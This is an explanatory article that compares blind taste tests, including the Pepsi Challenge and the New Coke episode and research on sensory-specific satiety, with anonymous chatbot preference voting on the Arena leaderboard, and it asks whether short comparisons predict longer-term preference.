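# Taste Tests, First Impressions and Chatbot Preference Rankings

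## How taste tests and chatbot votes are run

In a taste test, people eat or drink samples of a product and report which one they prefer or how much they like each. Food companies run these tests when they develop a product or change a recipe, and one of them, the Pepsi Challenge, became a famous advertising campaign. Since 2023, people have compared chatbots in a similar way. Visitors to a website ask two anonymous chatbots the same question, read both answers and vote for the better one. The website's operators use the votes to produce a public ranking of the models, called a preference leaderboard.

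Taste tests and chatbot votes are short comparisons that people use to learn how well something will do over a longer period. A drinks company wants to know what customers will keep buying for months, and someone choosing a chatbot wants to know which one will serve well over many conversations. Whether the winner of the short comparison also does best over time depends a good deal on how much the judge tries, for how long, what the alternatives are, and exactly what the tester asks.

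### What taste testers ask, and where

Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive and judge products, use two terms for the question put to people and two for the place where the test happens. In a paired preference test, people say which of two samples is better, while in a hedonic rating they say how much they like one sample. In a central location test, people come to a laboratory, hall or shopping centre, and in a home use test they take the product home. A company can ask either question in either place.

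The paired preference test is the simpler kind, in which each person tastes two samples and names a favourite. *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, a collection of advice from members of the European Sensory Network (ESN), recommends a panel of about 80 to 100 consumers from the target market. The samples carry codes instead of brand names, which makes the test blind, meaning that the tasters don't know who made which sample. Each person gets the two samples in random order. The tester counts the choices and uses a statistical table to check whether the majority is bigger than chance would plausibly produce. With 100 tasters and the customary 5 percent threshold, the majority has to be at least 61 to 39.

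An even split is harder to interpret than a win. The tasters may like both samples equally, or half may firmly prefer A and half B, and the count would be the same. Eliza Kostyra, the sensory analyst who explains the method for ESN, suggests following up with a descriptive analysis of aroma, texture and flavour. If the products differ, a divided panel becomes the more likely explanation, and the losing recipe might still sell as a niche product.

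A preference also doesn't show how good either sample is, since someone may prefer A to B and find both unacceptable. In a hedonic rating, people score each sample separately, often on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely", so the tester learns roughly how acceptable each product is and how far apart the two are. The recommended panel is again at least 80 to 100 people. The same people may score both products, or a different group may score each one, in which case nobody compares them directly. Ratings take longer to collect and vary more than choices do. The order of the questions also affects the answers, so ESN members advise asking about overall liking before flavour or texture. They also insist that trained tasters not be used for either preference tests or hedonic ratings, because they no longer react as ordinary consumers would.

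In a central location test, the judge usually gets a small portion and finishes in one sitting, under conditions the tester controls. In a home use test, the tester gives up most of that control. Iowa State University's *Home Use Tests (HUT)*, a chapter in a laboratory manual for food development students, describes an ideal of 100 consumers in three diverse markets, who use the product as they would if they had bought it. They decide how much to eat and with what, and other members of the household may answer too. The test has no standard length, but according to the chapter, it may allow people to sample coffee, spicy food and other products that tire the palate over time. The questionnaire asks for nine-point ratings and can cover the packaging, the serving size and the price people would pay.

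Home use tests are expensive. The maker loses secrecy, has little or no control over how people use the product, and may get back as few as a quarter of the questionnaires. Iowa State University places the home use test last, just before launch, so if a company has already picked its recipe by testing small portions, a recipe that would have done better at home may never be tested there.

### One vote, from the prompt to the reveal

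The best-known preference leaderboard opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its ranking for text conversations listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Since August 2025, the total has included votes on models no longer listed, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The company also ranks models for images, video, web development and other uses, and claims more than 82 million votes across all its rankings (Arena, 2026).

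A vote begins when a user types a prompt. There is no set list of questions, so one person may ask for a poem and the next for help with a spreadsheet. Arena then draws two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of the system, reported that the average answer was 269 tokens long as of January 2024. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text, and 269 of them make about 200 English words, so a voter has about 400 words to read on average.

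The user then decides, in the words of Arena's *How It Works*, "which answer best fits your needs". Users can normally vote for the first answer, the second answer, a tie, or both bad. If they can't decide, they can continue the conversation with the same two models before voting. The models' names appear after the vote, and if the user continues, two newly drawn models answer the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Visitors can also compare two models by name or chat with just one, but only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chats with a single model normally don't include a vote.

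Most votes follow very little conversation. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July of that year and found that about 70 percent of votes were the first in their session. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that, on the site's new interface, 17.76 percent of these first votes came after more than one exchange, so about 82 percent came after one prompt and one pair of answers. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate that 58 percent of all votes came from users who had seen only one exchange in that session.

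The remaining 30 percent of votes are the second and later ones in a session, and one session ran to 118 votes. In these later rounds, the two new models are given the conversation so far, including the answer that won the previous round, which a different model may have written. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model is given the previous answer from its own side. Users casting these later votes have had a longer conversation without necessarily spending more time with either of the models they are comparing.

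The single-exchange share may have fallen since. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, its word for comparisons between two anonymous models, and since 12 May it has counted those votes too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these battles include earlier context and tend to involve longer and harder requests. The ballot is also different, as users pick A or B or skip, and Arena discards the skips. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, so Arena now corrects the scores for this. Taste testers vary the serving order to guard against a similar problem.

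The founders hoped to capture something broader than a choice between two answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in their slides presenting *Chatbot Arena* at a machine-learning conference in 2024. In their worked example, a voter notices that one answer misreads the question while the other is correct and well organised, and so votes for the second. This is the favourable case, because the voter can see immediately which answer is right.

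### From votes to a score

A taste panel compares two products and stops. A leaderboard has hundreds of competitors, most of which have met only some of the others, and its operators need one number for each. Arena gets it from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into strength scores. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

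$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores make the exponent zero and the probability one half. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with the number e in place of 10 and without the 400, which changes only the units: one of theirs is about 174 of these.

Inverting the formula gives A's lead over B as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of A's vote share to B's. If 55 percent of voters choose A and 45 percent choose B, the ratio is 1.222, its logarithm is 0.087, and the lead is about 35 points. A split of 52 to 48 gives a ratio of 1.083 and a lead of about 14 points.

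| Split of votes between A and B | Lead of A in points |
|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 7 |
| 52 to 48 | 14 |
| 55 to 45 | 35 |
| 61 to 39 | 78 |
| 75 to 25 | 191 |

When there are many models, a computer searches for the set of scores that would make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 500 to every score leaves each prediction the same. The operators therefore have to fix one model's score at an arbitrary value. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. As with the paired preference test, a reader can't tell from a score of 1,500 whether people find a model's answers good. Voters can press "both bad", but the final score has no zero point that would show the answers were poor.

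The formula also places all models on a single scale. If A leads B by 35 points and B leads C by 35, then A leads C by 70, and the formula predicts a 60 to 40 split between A and C whether or not anyone has compared them. Real preferences may not fit a single scale. When two groups of voters have opposite tastes, two very different models can get equal scores, just as two groups of tasters can produce an even split. Arena also adds terms to the basic formula, including style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

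The gaps at the top are small. On the list of 22 November 2026, the first model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 7 points above the second and 34 above the fifteenth. By the formula, voters would choose it over the second about 51 times in 100 and over the fifteenth about 55 times. A standard taste panel of 100 people, which needs a split of 61 to 39 to find a preference, would miss even the larger difference most of the time.

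Arena can report such gaps because it collects thousands of votes per model, but even that is not always enough to tell two models apart. The Chinese news site IT之家 published the following week's scores with margins of error in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The leader scored 1,527 ± 10 on 4,255 votes, and the second model scored 1,520 ± 5 on 28,856. The report treats gaps within the margin as ties. Chiang and colleagues proposed a stricter method, in which a model's rank is one plus the number of rivals whose whole margin lies above its own. By that rule, at least the top four models would have shared first place that week.

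### Four differences between a test and ordinary use

A short test differs from ordinary use in how much people consume, whether a rival is present, how much time passes before they judge, and the setting. A home use test can change all four at once, so if a drink wins in the shopping centre and loses at home, the maker cannot tell from the reversal alone which difference was responsible.

The most obvious difference from ordinary use is that people sample much less in a test. A taster takes a small portion, while a customer drinks the whole can. A chatbot voter reads a couple of short answers, but a regular user may read thousands of words a week across many kinds of tasks.

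In a paired preference test, and in every vote that counts on Arena, people compare two candidates, which draws attention to the differences between them. At home, most people have one drink at a time, and while they work they usually use one chatbot at a time. Taste testers can avoid the direct comparison in the laboratory by having separate groups rate one product each, but Arena's text ranking includes no votes in which people rate a single chatbot on its own.

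Liking can rise or fall with repeated exposure, which means meeting the same product again over days or weeks. Some qualities also show only after use. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe, a legal letter or a piece of code can vote before cooking, sending or running it. A later judgement, meaning a rating or choice made after longer use or once the results are known, may draw on facts that nobody had when the person voted.

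A central location test takes away the meal, the company, the label and the price, while a leaderboard vote takes away the chatbot's name and any trust or habit the user associates with it. The vote is closer to ordinary life than a tasting booth in one respect, because voters bring their own questions. Chiang and colleagues left the prompt box empty because they wanted requests that resemble real use. Some of those prompts surely come from people who need the answer, and others from people who only want to see how two models handle a riddle.

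## The Pepsi Challenge and New Coke

New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola launched in 1985, is the usual example of a drink that did well in taste tests but badly at home. Tasters preferred it to the old recipe, but customers protested, and the company brought the old one back after 79 days. Many writers blame the tests for giving tasters only a sip, because a sweetness that pleases in a sip becomes tiresome over a whole can. This may well be true of colas, but there is very little published evidence for it, and it fits the events of 1985 rather poorly.

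### Ten years of blind tasting

According to Damn Interesting's *The American Gustation Crisis of 1985*, the Pepsi Challenge began in 1975, when Pepsi's marketers set up booths in American shopping centres and asked passers-by to taste two colas from covered cans and say which they preferred. It was in effect a blind paired preference test at a central location. Gladwell's *Blink* (2005), a popular book about snap judgements, describes the television commercials, in which dedicated Coke drinkers sipped from two glasses and always found that they had picked Pepsi.

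Accounts differ on how far ahead Pepsi was. *Big Launches are Hard to Predict* (Kohavi, 2024) gives a split of only 52 to 48, citing Thomas Oliver's 1986 book *The Real Coke, the Real Story*. According to Gladwell, Pepsi won Coca-Cola's private blind tests 57 to 43. That 14-point margin fits another passage Kohavi takes from Oliver, in which old Coke loses such tests by 10 to 15 points. In a repeat of the test, a 57 to 43 split would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level with about 200 tasters, but a 52 to 48 split would need about 2,400. Live Science's *Cola Wars Fought in the Brain* reports that in a later brain-imaging study, 67 people chose the two drinks equally often when they tasted them blind.

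According to Gladwell, 18 percent of soft drink users in 1972 said they drank only Coke and 4 percent only Pepsi, but by the early 1980s the figures were 12 and 11 percent. Roy Stout, who ran Coca-Cola's consumer research, pointed out that Coke was losing market share even though it had twice as many vending machines as Pepsi, more shelf space, a larger advertising budget and competitive prices. He therefore suspected the taste. He considered how much each company spent on advertising, but not how good the advertising was. Darrel Rhea, a market researcher whom Gladwell interviewed, thought Pepsi was gaining because it had aimed at young people and hired Michael Jackson.

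Coca-Cola began a $4 million programme to develop and test a new recipe, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. By September 1984, its technical staff had one that beat Pepsi by six to eight points in blind tests. Pepsi drinkers, who had preferred Pepsi to old Coke by about 70 to 30, split evenly between Pepsi and the new recipe, according to Kohavi's summary of Oliver. The new recipe beat old Coke by 55 to 45 in a blind test, and 61 percent of tasters chose it when they knew they were drinking Coke, according to a Los Angeles Times report at the time of the launch, *Coke Fans in a Fizz Over New Formula*.

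The newspaper also reported that the company had surveyed more than 190,000 people in 25 cities. That total covers four years of research, and the staff finished the final recipe only seven months before the launch. Many of those people may therefore have tasted something else, though Gladwell writes as if they had all tasted the final recipe. This hardly weakens the result, because 1,000 tasters would have been enough to show that a 55 to 45 split was unlikely to be due to chance.

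A more serious problem was that tasters said only which cola they preferred, while the executives were deciding whether to stop selling one of them. The executives had considered keeping both, Kohavi writes, but they feared that two Cokes would divide the company's sales and leave Pepsi in first place. They also disliked having a flagship that was not the best-tasting cola. Yet 45 of every 100 blind tasters had preferred the drink that the company was about to discontinue, and a paired preference test doesn't measure how strongly they would object to losing it.

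### Seventy-nine days

Roberto Goizueta, Coca-Cola's chief executive, announced the change on 23 April 1985 and called it "the surest move the company ever made". By June, the company's telephone line was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change, according to *New Coke*, Coca-Cola's own history of the episode. Klein (2015), in *Why Coca-Cola's 'New Coke' Flopped*, gives much higher figures of 5,000 angry calls a day within weeks and 8,000 by June. Some customers filled their basements with the old drink, and protesters poured the new one into sewers. On 11 July, executives apologised and said the old recipe would return as Coca-Cola classic.

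New Coke was the only Coke for 79 days, then stayed on sale alongside Coca-Cola Classic. The company renamed the newer drink Coke II in 1990 and discontinued it in 2002. Once both drinks were on the shelf, Classic quickly outsold New Coke. According to Klein, it was also ahead of Pepsi within a few months. The sip explanation is meant to explain why customers bought more of the drink that had lost the blind tests.

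### The case for the sip explanation

Gladwell relies mainly on Carol Dollard, who worked for Pepsi for many years in new-product development. She told him she had often seen a central location test give one result and a home use test give the opposite. In a sip test people like the sweeter product, she said, but over a whole bottle or can the sweetness can become "overpowering or cloying". Pepsi is sweeter than Coke and has a burst of citrus flavour that fades over the course of a can. Gladwell argues that both qualities help Pepsi in a sip test like the Pepsi Challenge, but that it loses these advantages when people drink a whole can.

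The explanation conflates two lengths of time. Dollard's remark about sweetness concerns a single can, which people finish in minutes, while Gladwell also asks readers to imagine taking a case home and giving an opinion after a few weeks. A drink could become tiresome halfway through a can but be just as welcome the next day, or it could taste fine throughout the can but lose its appeal over a month.

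No published data seem to support Dollard's claim. In his notes to the chapter, Gladwell cites Oliver's book for the Coke story but no study comparing sips with cans. Dollard was well placed to see such reversals, and there is no particular reason to doubt that she did. But she doesn't say how many products reversed and how many did not, and people tend to remember surprises. Even many reversals wouldn't show that portion size was responsible, because a home use test changes more than the portion. The next section covers controlled studies of sips and full portions, which are better evidence.

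Another market researcher gives much the same account in a Freaky Trigger blog post, *How to rig a taste test* (2007). According to the post, Pepsi wins if people take a sip, and Coke tends to win if they drink a small glass. The writer says colleagues cite the effect to show why testing needs strict procedures, but gives no figures either. The post appeared two years after *Blink*, so the two accounts may not be independent.

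Later retellings sound more scientific. LitCharts' *Kenna's Dilemma*, a study guide to Gladwell's chapter, cites unnamed "studies" for the reversal and describes versions of the Pepsi Challenge in which people took home a case of each drink, which Gladwell had only asked his readers to imagine.

Before New Coke, Coca-Cola answered the Pepsi Challenge with the message "One sip is not enough", arguing that people would appreciate Coke over a whole glass, as Kohavi recounts. The company had an interest in saying this because it was losing sip tests, but the argument could still be true. It nevertheless went on to look for a recipe that would win those tests.

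Slate's *Sweet Sorrow* uses the sip explanation to account for New Coke's failure, because Americans drink soda by the can and the large bottle. But this can't explain how the revolt began, since people objected before they had time to tire of the new drink's sweetness. Dan Lauck, a television reporter in San Antonio who drank about twelve small bottles of Coke a day, heard the news on 23 April and bought 110 cases of the old drink for $979, as Oliver relates in *The Real Coke, the Real Story*. Patricia Kenyon, a Californian who had drunk Coke for more than 40 years, told the Los Angeles Times it was "like tearing down the Statue of Liberty" before the new drink had reached her local shops. Cloying may have mattered later, and may be one reason Classic outsold New Coke once people could buy both.

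### Two cases for each of 200 households

Coca-Cola also tested a new recipe in people's homes. Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, wrote his note after seeing another presentation that blamed New Coke's failure on sip tests. He thought it unlikely that professional researchers would have overlooked such a simple problem. According to a passage he takes from Oliver, the company sent two cases of a trial product to each of 200 households of heavy soft drink users. The company used regular Coke bottles and told the families only that the drink was "processed differently", and they overwhelmingly approved of it.

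This is good evidence against the claim that Coca-Cola asked only about sips. It also counts a little against the idea that people who like a new cola at first must tire of it at home. Two cases would last a household well beyond one sitting, and these families had not turned against the drink by the time they finished them.

The test leaves much open, though. Coca-Cola's technical staff kept changing the recipe afterwards, so the families did not drink the version that went on sale, and Kohavi doesn't mention how sweet theirs was. He also doesn't mention a control group that received old Coke with the same story. Without one, some of the approval may have been gratitude for two free cases, or the effect of the familiar bottle. The families could also have approved of the drink and still preferred old Coke, because nobody seems to have asked them to compare the two. And since they believed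 they were drinking Coke made by a slightly different process, they had no reason to think they were losing anything.

The account is also indirect. Kohavi lightly reworded what he took from Oliver, and Oliver must have got the result from the company or its staff. In a review that shares the book's title, *The real Coke, the real story*, Nocera noted Oliver's claim to have interviewed all the main figures but suspected that much of the book was a rehash of Oliver's newspaper reports. The household test probably happened much as Kohavi describes it, but the account gives no figure for the "overwhelming approval".

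### What the name did to the taste

Gladwell's second explanation, which gets less attention than the sip, is that people ordinarily know they are drinking Coke, so they taste the brand along with the drink. His best example is a series of tests on two inexpensive brandies, Christian Brothers and E&J. When 200 people tasted them without names, the brandies came out about level. A second group of 200 knew the names, and Christian Brothers did better. For a third group, the testers placed the bottles in the background, and E&J moved ahead. When they served each brandy from the other's bottle, Christian Brothers won by the biggest margin.

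Raghubir, Tyebjee and Lin (2008) argue in *The Sense and Nonsense of Consumer Product Testing* that people are unaware of how much names, packaging and other cues affect what they taste, so they can't report it when asked. A company that relies on blind tests may therefore misjudge how customers will react to the product in the shop. New Coke is one of the paper's examples.

The 61 percent result conflicts with a simple version of this explanation. The new recipe did better when tasters knew they were drinking Coke than it did in the blind test, so the name was helping it before the launch. The name hurt it after the launch. According to a passage of Oliver's book that Kohavi quotes, Stout kept testing during the protests and found that New Coke still beat Pepsi in blind tests, but that Pepsi won "overwhelmingly" when tasters knew the brands.

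This may be the most informative result of the affair, even without percentages. Blind tasters still preferred New Coke to Pepsi, as they had before the launch, and they presumably drank it in the same small amounts. Since then, people had learned that it had replaced the old Coke and that many others were angry about it. If sweetness had been the main problem, there would be no obvious reason for the result to depend on the label.

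The company's leaders blamed emotional attachment to the original, which its president, Donald Keough, said all their research had failed to measure or reveal. This explanation flatters the company because it presents a mistake as a tribute to the product. But it fits the people who stockpiled the old drink before trying the new one. Something similar happened in 2025, when OpenAI removed the chatbot model GPT-4o and some users protested. Some of the Coke protesters, however, may have been angry simply because they were among the 45 percent who thought the old drink tasted better.

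### The objectors in the focus groups

In 1982, Coca-Cola showed mock advertisements for a new Coke to 2,000 people in ten cities and asked whether they would try it, switch to it or be upset, according to The Branding Journal's *New Coke*. Between 10 and 12 percent of Coke drinkers said they would be unhappy, and half of those expected to accept it in the end, which implied that only 5 or 6 percent would stay unhappy. Klein writes that the market researchers never asked people how they would feel if the new recipe replaced the old one, which may be true of the blind tastings but not of this survey.

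The company also held focus groups, in which a handful of people discuss a product together. Loyal Coke drinkers in these groups objected strongly, and the researchers dismissed them as a minority. According to *Focus Group Composition in Heterogeneous Populations* (Deis, 2013), a thesis on how such groups form opinions, they did so because the other participants tended to side with whoever opposed the change, which Coca-Cola treated as a flaw in the method.

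In 1992, the marketing scholar Robert Schindler drew nearly the opposite lesson. As Deis reports, he argued that companies can use focus groups to estimate social influence, or how much people will change one another's minds. A survey records what each person thinks alone, but people talk after a launch. If a few determined objectors can persuade the rest of a focus group, they may do the same in an office or a family. On this view, the survey and the focus groups were both accurate, and the focus groups came closer to what happened in the summer of 1985.

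Deis turns the idea into a simple model. Everyone who welcomes a change starts with an opinion of 1, and every objector starts at 0. People then meet in random pairs, and each moves some way towards the other:

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{(c+t)\,x_t + y_t}{c+t+1}$$

In this formula, x is a person's own opinion, y is the opinion of the person they meet, t is the number of earlier meetings, and c is how strongly the person holds their opinion. In one of his examples, Deis sets c to 10 for objectors and 1 for everyone else. When a supporter meets an objector in the first round, the supporter's opinion drops from 1 to 0.5, while the objector's rises from 0 to about 0.09. The average opinion therefore falls over time, although nobody has learned anything new about the product. If both sides hold their views equally strongly, the average does not change.

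The 1982 survey allows a rough trial of the model. With 12 percent objectors and the same two strengths, average opinion starts at 0.88 and settles at about 0.75. A company that simply counted the objectors would not have expected this fall, but the public as a whole would still be fairly favourable. Private conversations of this kind don't turn 12 percent into a national revolt unless the objectors are far more stubborn or more numerous, or can reach more than one person at a time.

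Opponents of New Coke reached many people in 1985. Libby Lavine, a Coke drinker in Michigan, placed a newspaper advertisement asking other fans of the old drink for letters and had a hundred within three days, Oliver writes. According to Coca-Cola, a group called the Old Cola Drinkers of America claimed to have recruited 100,000 people. The protests may have influenced what others thought of New Coke, but people who were already strongly attached to the old drink would also have written letters and joined. A record of what the same people thought before and after they heard the protests would be much better evidence of social influence.

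### Tasters who cannot tell, and letters on cups

Gay Mullins, founder of the Old Cola Drinkers, took a taste test for the Seattle Times in June 1985. He had denounced New Coke as sweeter and flatter than the original and said he had put $45,000 into the campaign against it. The newspaper gave him six colas, then three, then two, and each time he failed to tell old Coke from new, as The Press' *Campaigner can't tell difference* (1985) reported. He picked Royal Crown, a third brand. Mullins blamed the number of colas and the melting ice, and said that in future he would insist on no more than three, with a salted cracker between sips.

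One man's result proves little, but it was not unusual. Raghubir and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people are poor at telling similar products apart and too confident that they can. Writers sometimes also cite a 1949 experiment, recounted by Kaswell (2011), in which the psychologists Pronko and Bowles gave 60 people three obscure colas. Almost everyone identified them as Coca-Cola, Pepsi or Royal Crown. The tasters had probably seldom or never drunk the obscure brands, so their answers show which names came to mind more than how well they could taste.

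Someone can also prefer a drink without being able to identify it by taste. Mullins may have sincerely missed a drink he couldn't pick out of a row of cups. The Freaky Trigger writer says that people in recognition tests assume the cola they like best is their usual one.

A narrow majority can conceal a clear preference when many tasters can't tell the drinks apart. Suppose 80 of 100 tasters can't distinguish two colas, and their guesses split 40 to 40. If the total is 55 to 45, the other 20 split 15 to 5, a three-to-one preference among those who noticed a difference. The total also doesn't show how much any of the tasters care about the difference.

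People who are guessing may be swayed by things that have nothing to do with taste. In Gladwell's account of the Pepsi Challenge, one glass was marked M and the other Q, and M was always Pepsi. If people like the letter M better than Q, Pepsi benefited. In a 1983 experiment whose abstract appears in *The taste test and confounding variables*, Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks gave 60 people the same cola in two cups, one marked L and the other S. The tasters overwhelmingly said that the cola in the S cup tasted better, whether it was Coke or Pepsi. The researchers concluded that cola tests should use no labels, not even single letters.

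The experiment shows that a letter can determine which drink people prefer when the drinks are identical. It doesn't show how much M helped Pepsi, because the researchers used different letters from Pepsi's, and Coke and Pepsi are different drinks. Pepsi also won Coca-Cola's private tests, which would be odd if the letters alone explained its wins, unless Coca-Cola used the same letters. Testers can easily keep the letters from favoring either drink by swapping them from one taster to the next.

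### The test that nobody ran

No one appears to have run the experiment needed to show that short exposure misled Coca-Cola. It would have compared the final recipe with the old one in a blind test, with one group taking sips and another drinking both at home for several weeks. If the first group had preferred the new recipe and the second the old one, the sip explanation would have strong support. The closest available evidence is the test in 200 households, where the families were content.

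New Coke is very weak evidence that sip tests mislead. It is much better evidence that people can reliably answer one question when a company needs the answer to another. More time with the drink might not have helped, because blind tasters still preferred New Coke to Pepsi during the protests, and the families who had two cases at home did not know that Coca-Cola meant to take the old drink away. A month-long blind test could have left the company just as confident and led to the same backlash that summer.

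## From a sip to a full glass

Carol Dollard claimed that a sweet cola can win a sip test but become cloying by the end of the can. For people's preference to reverse in one sitting, they must tire of the sweet cola faster than they would tire of its rival. There is good evidence that people like a drink less as they go on, but if both drinks lose their appeal at the same rate, people will still prefer the one they liked better at the first sip.

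Researchers use the word "taste" for quite different amounts. In *Laboratory hedonic ratings as predictors of consumption*, Zandstra (1999) compared four of them, using the same 36 people, whose average age was 21, and yogurts containing 1 to 30 percent sugar. People tasted and spat, tasted and swallowed, ate a fixed 300 grams, or ate as much as they wanted. Many sweetness ratings come from people who spat the sample out, which leaves the stomach out of the test. Swallowing a spoonful involves the stomach but hardly fills it, 300 grams is a real portion, and free eating also lets people stop when they have had enough.

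### The sweetness people like best

Adding sugar to an unsweetened drink makes most people like it more, until it becomes too sweet and they start to like it less. A graph of liking against sugar therefore looks like an upside-down U. Other things being equal, a taster should prefer the sweeter of two drinks if both contain less sugar than their ideal, and the less sweet one if both contain more.

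The ideal varies from person to person. In *Oral sensory phenotype identifies level of sugar and fat required for maximal liking*, Hayes and Duffy (2008) modelled it for mixtures of milk and sugar and linked it to measurable differences in sense of taste. Some people have no peak in the usual range. *Liking for Sweet Taste, Sweet Food Intakes, and Sugar Intakes* describes a quick way to sort people, using 10 millilitres of sugar water about three times as sweet as an ordinary soft drink. "Sweet likers" enjoy even that, "sweet dislikers" don't, and a middle group follows the upside-down U. Preferences also change with age. When Desor and Beauchamp retested 44 people nine years after testing them at ages 11 to 15, most preferred less sugar than before. A panel with many teenagers may therefore pick a sweeter recipe than their parents would.

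In *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics*, Cheung, Kramer and colleagues (2022) used two methods to find the sugar level that each of 21 healthy adults liked best. In the paired method, people chose between two samples, then compared the one they preferred with the next level up or down, usually until they had preferred one level to those directly above and below it. In the other method, they rated every level separately. The paired method found a slightly lower preferred sugar level than the ratings did, so comparing samples directly did not in itself make people prefer sweeter drinks. The type of drink made a bigger difference than the method, as people wanted about half as much sugar in vanilla milk as in water.

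The same people did these tests both in the laboratory and at home, where a researcher guided them by video call. They tasted 10 millilitres at a time in both places, and the level they liked best was virtually identical. The study was small, and a supervised tasting is not much like ordinary drinking. Still, if people prefer a sweet recipe in a shopping centre but not at home, the change of setting is probably not the main reason.

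### Tiring of one food and not another

Sensory-specific satiety is the drop in how much someone likes a food as they eat it, compared with foods they haven't eaten. Rolls, Rolls and colleagues measured it in 32 students who came to an Oxford laboratory for lunch (*Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, 1981). Each student tasted eight foods, including chicken, chocolate, raisins and bread, without swallowing, and rated them from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). The researchers then gave each student more of one randomly chosen food than anyone could finish and told them to eat until they felt satisfied. Two minutes after the meal, the students tasted and rated all eight again.

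On average, students' ratings dropped by 0.97 points for the food they had eaten and by 0.27 for the others. The scale is four points wide, so the rating of the eaten food dropped by about a quarter of the range, and most of that drop was specific to that food. Twenty minutes after the meal, the drops were still 0.83 and 0.26. The body can't have absorbed much of a meal within two minutes, so the early drop probably comes partly from the taste and the experience of eating.

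The students who ate roast beef, however, still found it pleasant. People may therefore tire of some foods faster than others, as the sip explanation assumes. But only four students ate each food, far too few to rank the foods with any confidence.

In a second experiment, 24 students ate either sausages or cheese on crackers. Their liking for what they ate fell by 1.06 points, while their liking for the other foods hardly changed. Rolls and colleagues then served an unexpected second course. Students who got the other food ate about 2,900 kilojoules of it, while those who got more of the same ate about 1,400. Across all 24 students, the correlation between the change in liking for a food and how much of it they ate in the second course was 0.68.

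The effect partly spreads to similar foods. Students who had eaten sausages also liked chicken less, but tended to like cookies and raisins more. In *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior*, Rolls, Rowe and Rolls (1982) tested this by changing one property of a food at a time, with 24 people in each experiment. For colour they used Smarties, sugar-coated chocolates that differ only in appearance. After people had eaten their fill of one colour, its rating fell 45 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, and the ratings of the other colours fell 33. More than half of the participants said the colours tasted different.

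With pasta, the rating for the shape people had eaten fell by 24 millimetres, and the ratings for the other shapes fell by 9. With cream cheese sandwiches in different flavours, the ratings fell by about the same amount, 11 millimetres for the flavour eaten and 9 for the others. Even so, people ate 15 percent more when the flavour changed between courses than when they had their favourite throughout.

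Two colas are more like two colours of Smarties than like sausages and raisins, so someone who has just finished a can of Pepsi has probably lost some appetite for Coke as well. Comparing a sip of each at that point may hide much of the change in the person's liking for Pepsi. It would be better to have people finish each drink on a separate day and rate it when they are done.

### Large sips, small sips and caramels

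A soft drink is much smaller than a filling lunch, but people also come to like a liquid less as they consume more of it. In *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content*, researchers doubled the volume of a liquid food without adding calories, and people's ratings of its pleasantness fell further. Doubling the calories without changing the volume had no additional effect. If soft drinks work the same way, people could tire of a large bottle of diet cola much as they do of a sugared one.

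Dutch researchers studied drinking by using a pump to give orangeade to 53 adults aged 18 to 29. On each of four visits, participants drank through a tube during a ten-minute session and stopped when they had had enough. The pump delivered either 20-gram sips with six seconds between them or 5-gram sips with one second between them, both at a rate of 150 grams a minute. The small sips kept orangeade in the mouth for about 30 seconds of every minute, compared with 15 seconds for the large ones.

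People drank 141 grams (29 percent) less sugared orangeade when they took small sips than when they took large ones, which implies totals of about 345 and 490 grams. With an artificially sweetened version, they drank 66 grams (16 percent) less. But sensory-specific satiety, which the researchers measured against milk and tomato juice, did not differ significantly between small and large sips. People seem to have reached similar satiety on less drink, probably because each gram spent longer in the mouth.

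The amounts were close to a normal can or small bottle, so the experiment is more relevant to cola than a sausage lunch is. People wanted the orangeade less by the end, even though they thought it tasted about as sweet as before. Their ratings of pleasantness usually fell more for the orangeade than for the milk and tomato juice, but not when they drank the sugared version in small sips. The experiment compares two ways of drinking a full portion. It can't show whether people tire of a sweeter drink faster, because the researchers matched the two orangeades for sweetness.

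In *Diet induced weight loss accelerates onset of negative alliesthesia in obese women*, Frankham, Gosselin and Cabanac (2005) gave sweet samples repeatedly until the taste became unpleasant. Negative alliesthesia is their term for a pleasant stimulus becoming less pleasant, and finally unpleasant, as a person keeps taking it. Ten obese women who had fasted overnight took a sample every three minutes and rated each one. Seven had chosen 7-gram caramels, and three had chosen 7 millilitres of a vanilla liquid meal. All ten enjoyed the samples at first. On average they became indifferent after 21.9 minutes, or about eight samples, and they gave up after a median of 33 minutes, or about twelve samples.

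Eight caramels weigh 56 grams, so a modest amount of something sweet removed the pleasure entirely. The women knew, though, that the session would end when they disliked the sample, which may have encouraged them to look for signs of dislike. After three months on a diet, they became indifferent sooner, after 16.2 minutes, so how quickly someone loses interest in a caramel doesn't depend only on the caramel. Each woman had only one kind of sample, so this experiment can't show whether sweeter things lose their appeal faster either.

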